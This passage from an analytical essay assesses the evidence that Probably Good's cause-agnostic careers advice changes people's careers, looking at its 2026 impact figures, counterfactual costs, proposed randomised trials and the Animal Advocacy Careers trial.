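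80,000 Hours would give her its case for AI, its ranking of problems, and a process for making her own list. It would encourage her not to rule out a problem just because it didn't interest her at first. For people who still can't get motivated, it suggests trying something else and mentions Probably Good as a source of help with a wider set of issues.

Dana and Tomas can each seek advice from both organisations. After Probably Good reopened its one-to-one advising in 2025, a reader asked which service to use, and Probably Good recommended applying to both. A second call would probably help Dana more than Tomas, because he has already settled the question the two organisations differ on most. If the advisers gave her conflicting advice, she could ask each one which assumption would have to change for them to agree with the other.

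## What evidence is there that the approach helps?

There is good evidence that many more people use Probably Good's services than before, and some evidence that the services affect people's careers. There is almost no evidence on whether its uncertain, agnostic style of advice works better than a confident ranking would. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of Probably Good, so most of the evidence comes from its own records.

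### Three routes to impact

The founders expected to do good in three ways, the most direct of which was to help people whom nobody else was advising. In its founding paper on impact, Probably Good described the careers guidance for global health, climate change, mental health and scientific research as sparse and fairly shallow. An earlier draft had put this more strongly, but the founders agreed to change the wording after a commenter pointed out that local groups, academic literature and 80,000 Hours' older articles already offered some guidance.

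The second route was to bring people into effective altruism. More than half of respondents to a 2018 survey of the movement said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, and 80,000 Hours reports that the figure was 59% in 2024. Careers advice can draw people in, but 80,000 Hours attracted them while promoting longtermism, so its success doesn't show that an adviser has to be agnostic to attract newcomers.

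The third route was to use broad advice to move people towards priority paths in steps, with an easier change first and perhaps a bigger one later. The founders hoped that Probably Good would lead more people into 80,000 Hours' top paths, so that even someone who cared only about those paths would see a benefit.

Probably Good's evidence for this "foot in the door" approach was that most local EA groups were open and agnostic, and that those groups did the most direct outreach. It called this evidence suggestive, which seems generous, since a practice can be common without working. In the discussion of its announcement, Probably Good proposed a better check: comparing the later careers of people who discovered 80,000 Hours through Probably Good's website with those of people who discovered it elsewhere. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who came through Probably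 Good might have been less interested in the priority paths to begin with.

### The 2026 assessment

In May 2026, Probably Good published highlights of an internal assessment covering roughly the previous year and a half. The organization reported helping more than 85 people move into impactful careers and more than 190 change their career plans. It also reported that more than 380 people had taken a total of more than 1,100 smaller steps, such as volunteering, donating, attending events or learning a skill.

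It described the 85 moves as 17 times the number in its previous evaluation period, with a few months still to go. That implies about five moves in the earlier period. The other growth figures also start from a low base:

| Measure | Latest figure | Reported growth | Implied earlier figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves into impactful careers | 85+ | 17 times | about 5 |
| Clicks on job listings per year | 150,000+ | 38 times | about 4,000 |
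| Newsletter subscribers | 13,000+ | 29 times | about 450 |
| LinkedIn followers | 9,000+ | 20 times | about 450 |

Multiples like these depend heavily on the starting point. A month earlier, *Launching a massively improved version of our job board* (Probably Good, 2026) reported more than fivefold growth for the board, because it compared the last 12 months with the 12 before.

The absolute numbers are more useful. Eighty-five moves in 18 months is about 57 a year, which is respectable for a small team. High Impact Professionals, which runs a programme for experienced workers, estimates that it supported more than 50 such moves in 2025.

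Probably Good's advisers held more than 500 calls after the relaunch. They also ran 18 workshops for over 380 participants and headhunted for 11 roles, passing on more than 240 referrals. The organisation paused the workshops and headhunting because advisers were giving them only a small part of their time, though it still thinks ambitious versions are probably worth trying. 80,000 Hours' experience suggests that 11 roles was too few to learn much from. Since 2023 it has carried out 491 searches for employers and knows of 24 hires in which a search made some difference, or about one in 20. At that rate, 11 searches would be more likely than not to produce no such hire.

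Clicks and subscriber counts are less direct evidence of an effect on anyone's career. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, when the board had about 960,000 clicks, or one known success for every 6,800 clicks. At that rate, the 150,000 clicks on Probably Good's board would have led to about 22 known successes. The true number could be higher, since 80,000 Hours thinks it may be missing up to two-thirds of its successes. Probably Good also plans to use paid channels to gain newsletter subscribers. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on paid marketing over two and a half years, then cut back after an analysis suggested that its advertisements weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough.

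### What would have happened anyway?

A commenter, Siobhan Ball, asked how Probably Good separates the changes it caused from those that would have happened anyway. Probably Good replied that it asks people how likely they were to change career without its services, reads any notes they provide, and looks at which services they used. It called this very much a work in progress. Probably Good doesn't explain in its published highlights how these judgements affected the count of 85.

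The cost of each additional move depends a lot on how many people would have made the same move anyway. Open Philanthropy's *Probably Good general support* (2024) records a grant of $2 million over two years. If Probably Good spent it evenly and had no other money, it spent $1.5 million in 18 months, or just under $18,000 for each of the 85 moves. If half of those people would have moved anyway, each additional move cost about $35,000. Whether either amount is worth spending depends on how much better the new jobs are than the old ones.

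People are poor judges of what they would have done without help, and someone who has just received free help may overstate its effect. Other successes are never reported. Probably Good asks people who find work through its job board to get in touch, saying that a short message makes a "huge difference" to what it and its funders can know about the board's impact. Overstated effects and unreported successes bias estimates of impact in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

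Aidan Alexander thanked Probably Good because the first person hired by FarmKind, which raises money for farm-animal charities, had heard about FarmKind through Probably Good. Probably Good clearly helped in this well-documented case, but how much it helped depends on who FarmKind would have hired otherwise and what the person it hired would have done instead.

Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) describes a case in more detail. In late 2021, Miri Muntean, a consultant in her twenties, found Probably Good's guide to founding nonprofits. She had assumed she would start something much later in life, once she had more experience. She credits the guide with helping her decide to apply to an incubator for new charities. In 2024 she co-founded the Access to Medicines Initiative, which works to keep contraceptives in stock at public clinics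 in Nigeria. The charity helped Katsina state pass a policy to fund contraceptives itself, and expects its current work there to save more than 100 lives over a year.

Muntean's story is some of the only evidence that connects the style of the advice to a result. She said the information felt "unbiased and thoughtful" and gave her a starting point. But she was already interested in entrepreneurship, and the incubator gave her training and a seed grant, so it could reasonably count her as its success too. A funder also chose her story to illustrate work it supports.

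Those projections came more than four years after Muntean read the guide. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that careers work can be harder to evaluate than its other grants, and that the effects of a career change can take years to become clear. It still thinks such grants may be among its best. Its later post, *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), describes $13 million in grants to 28 careers organisations. The funder expects these grants to produce about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, but calls its estimates early and uncertain. Applicants differed widely in how they tracked their results, and the funder is considering a project to set clearer standards, which would make it easier to compare one adviser's 85 moves with another's 50.

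### Did the approach cause the growth?

Even if Probably Good caused all 85 moves, they wouldn't show that agnosticism or modesty had helped, because so much else changed at the same time. The organisation had a large new grant and a new director. It hired two advisers, and *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (Probably Good, 2025) reported that its advising capacity had roughly doubled since the relaunch. Then 80,000 Hours turned to AI, leaving people interested in other causes with fewer places to go for advice. The principles dated from 2020 and were already in force during the earlier period, when there were about five moves.

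The founders had expected measurement to be difficult. They planned to begin with short-term signs, such as changes in people's values, beliefs and plans, and warned that these would be noisy and come from small samples. They offered one-to-one advice so early partly to see how their advice affected people.

### The trial that a commenter proposed

A commenter on the 2020 announcement suggested a small randomised trial. Probably Good would pick applicants who suited either organisation, advise a random half and refer the rest to 80,000 Hours, which could do the same in reverse. Both would guarantee every participant a call. Researchers could then see which group more often entered 80,000 Hours' priority paths, and whether those people stayed, enjoyed the work and did it well.

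Another commenter liked the idea but doubted that it would work. Most measures of a career's success vary widely between people and aren't very informative. The two organisations also had different goals, since 80,000 Hours hoped that a few people would enter top paths while Probably Good hoped for modest improvements among many. People assigned to one adviser could also consult the other, which Probably Good now encourages.

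The last objection, sample size, is serious, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 10% of applicants would make a valuable move within a year without a call, and 15% would with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 680 people in each group. Only one group would get calls, but those 680 calls would still be about a third more than the roughly 500 Probably Good had held by May 2026. The difference between two competent advisers would probably be smaller. If one had a success rate of 13% and the other 15%, the trial would need about 4,700 people in each group.

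The sceptic also suggested an easier test. Probably Good was likely to have more applicants than it could advise, so it could pick whom to advise at random and send all the applicants the same follow-up survey. This would measure how much a call helps compared with no call. To test agnosticism, Probably Good would instead have to vary the advice itself, perhaps by giving a random half of its readers a ranked list of careers and the other half its usual tools.

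### The nearest real trial

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, has run a randomized trial of a one-hour careers call. It invited 68 of the 134 applicants at random and told the others that it couldn't help. Sixty-two calls took place. It also ran a parallel trial of a nine-week online course with 321 applicants. Six months after people applied, it surveyed them about their attitudes, career plans, recent actions and expected impact.

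People invited to a call had done more about their careers than people in the control group. For example, the share who reported a new role that they thought could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher. They also rated their expected impact about a quarter of a point higher on the survey's scale. Career plans improved by a similar amount in both trials, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the trial of calls.

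Many participants, more of them in the control groups, didn't answer the second survey, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, it found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which didn't depend on survey responses, and found those results promising. But it did so only 7.5 to 13 months after people had applied, which is early for a career change.

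The trial makes it somewhat more likely that Probably Good's calls help too, since the format is much the same. It doesn't test agnosticism about causes, because Animal Advocacy Careers works on a single cause. But the organisation came to suspect that calls do most for people who are already keen to help animals but don't yet know much about effective altruism, which favours advising a broad audience.

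### Could a broad entry point weaken the movement?

A commenter on the 2020 announcement worried that Probably Good could do harm that counting career changes wouldn't reveal. If it brought in many people who had chosen a cause largely by chance and wouldn't reconsider it, the movement could lose some of its commitment to comparing causes impartially. Members would find it harder to coordinate or get useful feedback, and the thoughtful newcomers the movement most wanted might lose interest. The commenter compared this to a hobby club gaining many members who don't care much about the hobby. They didn't think the harm was likely, or a reason to abandon the project.

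The founders replied that they covered a broader range of causes than 80,000 Hours, but no broader than the movement's conferences and charity evaluators did. They said their standards of reasoning would be the same as everyone else's. They also planned to stay small and do little marketing until they had a better idea of whether they were doing good.

The founders had said that one benefit of their approach was its appeal to people who weren't yet willing to weigh their cause against others. The commenter accepted most of their reasoning but objected that some of those people never would be willing. The founders replied that someone still thinking a question through is different from someone who reasons badly, and that in practice they would give their limited advising time to people who could have a meaningful impact. They admitted that they were still working out what an agnostic form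 of effective altruism meant.

Staying small was a good safeguard in 2020, but Probably Good is no longer small and is planning for another tenfold increase. The rest of the reply and the third route to impact both depend on newcomers already comparing causes or learning to. The animal advocacy trial gives a little reason to doubt that they do. It surveyed people's views on which causes matter most, and neither the call nor the nine-week course had any clear effect on those views.
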